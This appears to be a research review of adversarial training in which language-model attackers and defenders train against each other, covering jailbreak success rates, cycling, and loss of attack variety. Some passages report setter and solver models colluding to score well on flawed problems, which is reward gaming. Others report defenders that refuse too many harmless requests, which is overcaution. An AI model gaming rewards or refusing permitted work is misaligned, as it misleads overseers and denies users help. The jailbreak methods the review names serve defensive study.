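AdvGame and GPT-Red use separate models for the attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also supports this choice on safety grounds, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe. That argument seems sound for a model the public will use, whatever the effect on training. But these studies don't compare shared and separate weights with everything else held constant, so they can't show how much sharing weights contributes to instability.

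### Do penalties towards a reference model help?

Penalizing a player for moving away from a reference strategy can stop cycling in simple games. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam used a similar penalty for moving away from the original language model, with weights of 0.1 and 0.01, though these weights aren't directly comparable because the rewards differ. Neither varied the weight to see whether cycling changed, so whether the penalty stops cycling in language models remains untested. SPIRAL used no such penalty and still trained stably for 400 steps once each role had its own baseline.

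AdvGame also smooths training by generating attacks and responses with a running average of each model's recent weights. With AdvGame's usual learning rule, removing this averaging raised attack success from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. But in the GRPO version, adding averaging raised the two rates from 14.9% to 33.6% and from 22.3% to 55.6%. A likely reason is that the usual rule can learn from text generated by a slightly different model, while GRPO works best with text from the current one. The large benefit under the usual rule is therefore not clear evidence that averaging stopped the players from cycling.

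### Attackers the defender never trained with

A learned attacker represents real attackers only if it finds the kinds of attack they would use. AdvGame's attacker writes ordinary language, and its defender did best against attacks written the same way. PAIR and TAP, two automated methods that also write readable attacks, succeeded against the trained Qwen model 7.2% and 10.0% of the time. GCG, which can produce unreadable strings, succeeded 25.3% of the time.

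The gap was larger for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. AdvGame training reduced the success of WildJailbreak attacks from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the success of DAN attacks fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice. Two defenses that don't train an attacker model reduced the DAN rate to 1% or less on a closely related Llama model, so the attacks weren't especially hard to stop. Training against the learned attacker apparently didn't prepare the defender for them.

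Self-RedTeam's defenders trained on single exchanges and remained vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. One such method, X-Teaming, succeeded 76% to 88% of the time against the three original Qwen models and 62% to 80% of the time after training.

In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found working attacks more often than the human participants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people might still find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red misses. In the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. On types of attack and task that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

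GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the 4% figure partly measures success against a familiar opponent. None of the tests described here trained a new attacker solely to beat the frozen final defender. In Go, an attacker trained that way defeated a program that had learned to beat all its earlier attackers.

### Cycling and a growing history of opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of cycles. The study used Core War, a game in which short programs share a simulated computer's memory and compete to crash each other. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposed changes to the programs but did not itself learn, and an evolutionary search kept the best program for each of many combinations of behavior.

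In each round, the search evolved a new champion to beat earlier ones. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues varied how many earlier champions it had to face and counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among trios of champions. Using ten earlier champions instead of only the latest reduced these cycles by 77% over all runs. This supports keeping an archive of past champions, though the archive didn't remove every cycle.

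Champions from 96 runs competed against 317 programs written by people. As the rounds went on, the champions beat or tied a growing share of these programs, even when each had trained against only its latest predecessor. So cycles didn't prevent progress here, nor did they in Funes and Pujals's number game, though they slowed it there. Champions from different runs also became more alike in behavior, though not in code, so opponents from other runs of the same method are less useful as independent tests.

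Training against a single fixed opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved one program against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3% of the human-written programs, at least one evolved program could win or tie, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them. By contrast, one champion from the runs with changing opponents beat 80% of the human-written programs by itself, though it was a selected example rather than an average.

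Wallace and colleagues looked for cycling by playing attacking language models from different stages of a training run against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, old and new. The attackers' success rate fell from time to time as defenders learned to resist a strategy, but it recovered when the attackers found another. The matches therefore suggest progress, with no sign that attackers forgot how to beat earlier defenders. They come from one controlled experiment in which models had to obey higher-priority instructions, so they don't rule out cycling in GPT-Red's full training.

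*DACE* (2026) describes forgetting by the defender. When the attacker settles on a few successful strategies, the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones. To counter this, the method rewards varied strategies and trains the defender against a pool of past attacks, much like a hall of fame.

### Loss of variety

In the best-documented failure, attackers settle on the same few attacks. The attacker in GPT-Red's early experiments often did this when it trained with only one defender. When it trained with several defenders that had different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one and choose its attack accordingly.

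Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, examined where the attacker's loss of variety begins. In every iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for attacks that succeeded. The main run trained the defender after every second iteration, a second run froze the defender, and a third halved the attacker's learning rate. Variety here means the average difference in meaning between attacks written for the same request, divided by its value before training.

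| | Both learn | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety after 12 iterations | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Variety after 24 iterations | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Share of attacks with the most common opening words, iterations 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

A learning defender delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. Each condition had only one run, but the gap of 0.39 after 12 iterations is much larger than the standard deviation of about 0.07 across three earlier runs of the main set-up, measured in the middle of training. A lower learning rate also seems mainly to have delayed the loss. When 40–50% of attacks succeeded, the slower attacker had a variety of 0.75, compared with 0.93 in the main run.

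These results seem to conflict with Self-RedTeam, where self-play kept attacks varied to the end of training. Timing may explain part of the difference. In Tava's main run, variety rose above its starting level for several iterations before it fell, so a shorter run would not have shown the decline. The defenders also differed. Tava's received only about 12 small updates at a time, and 57–65% of attacks in training still succeeded at the end, so training put little pressure on the attacker to change attacks that already worked.

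Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to the reward. New attacks that resembled a previous success were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, and this advantage was about the same with a frozen defender. A reward for success alone therefore pulls the attacker towards what has already worked. The scoring formula adds to this late in training. Each attack's score is its result minus the average for the 16 attacks on the same request, divided by their standard deviation. When only one attack succeeds, it scores nearly 4 and each failure about −0.26, but when 15 succeed, each success scores about 0.26 and the one failure nearly −4. Once most attacks succeed, training therefore mainly penalizes failures. Attacks with unusual openings failed somewhat more often, so training pushed the attacker away from them, even though they still succeeded 52% of the time late in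 the main run.

The attacks became much more similar in meaning during training, but the overlap in three-word phrases between them hardly changed, so a developer could easily miss the change.

### Problem-setters and solvers

Similar failures appear when one model sets problems and another solves them, although the two aren't strict opponents. In a common design, the setter earns the most reward for problems that the solver gets right about half the time, so improvement in the solver doesn't automatically reduce the setter's reward. This design resembles the older practice of rewarding opponents that distinguish between players, and it should keep the problems at a useful level of difficulty.

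The weak point of this training is how it decides which answers are correct. In a board game, the rules limit the moves and determine the winner. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that questions in ordinary language have no comparable check. Some systems treat the solver's most frequent answer as correct, so both models can score well on a badly written problem if the solver keeps giving the same wrong answer. This is a form of the collusion that Pollack and Blair described.

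The same study found that the setter's problems stopped becoming more varied early in training, at about the stage where the solver's ability had leveled off in earlier research. Measures based on wording didn't detect the change. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes two ways a setter's problems can seem more varied than they are. The setter can use new wording for problems that require the same skill. It can also produce a varied set in each iteration but return to the same types of problem in later ones. This second pattern is cycling, and rewarding variety only within the current set can't prevent it. Comparing the skills that new problems require with those required in earlier iterations would address both.

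### Which predicted failures have appeared

The table applies the failures known from coevolution to the experiments with language models. "Tested" means that the results could have revealed the failure.

| Predicted failure | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | Observed | Tava's attackers, GPT-Red with one defender, problem-setters |
| Over-specialization | Observed | Attackers trained against a frozen defender, Core War programs evolved against one opponent |
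| Cycling | Observed in some settings, tested and not found in another | Found in Core War and problem-setting, not in GPT-Red's matches between checkpoints |
| Forgetting | Reported for defenders, tested and not found for attackers | *DACE* for defenders, GPT-Red for attackers |
| Disengagement | Tested and not found | Tava's runs |
| Mediocre stable state | Partly observed | Defenders that refuse too many harmless requests |
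| Drift caused by luck | Never tested separately | No experiment varied only the number of contests per update |

Disengagement is a risk for methods that learn by comparing several attacks on the same request. In a group of 16 attacks, the attacker learns nothing if all fail or all succeed. When each attack has a 1% chance of success, all 16 fail 85% of the time. In Tava's runs, however, between 76% and 97% of attacks belonged to groups with mixed results. AdvGame's paired comparisons avoid such ties because the judge can rank one failed attack above another, although that ranking may be little more than noise.

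A defender that refused everything would be the clearest case of a mediocre stable state, since no harmful request would succeed and the attacker couldn't learn how to make one work. The rewards for helping with harmless requests prevented this extreme, but some unnecessary refusals remained. After AdvGame training, the Llama model helped with 69.9% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, down from 98.8%, while the Qwen model still helped with 94.4%. The AdvGame study attributes the difference to the weaker Llama attacker, which probably produced too few convincing harmless requests for the defender to learn from.
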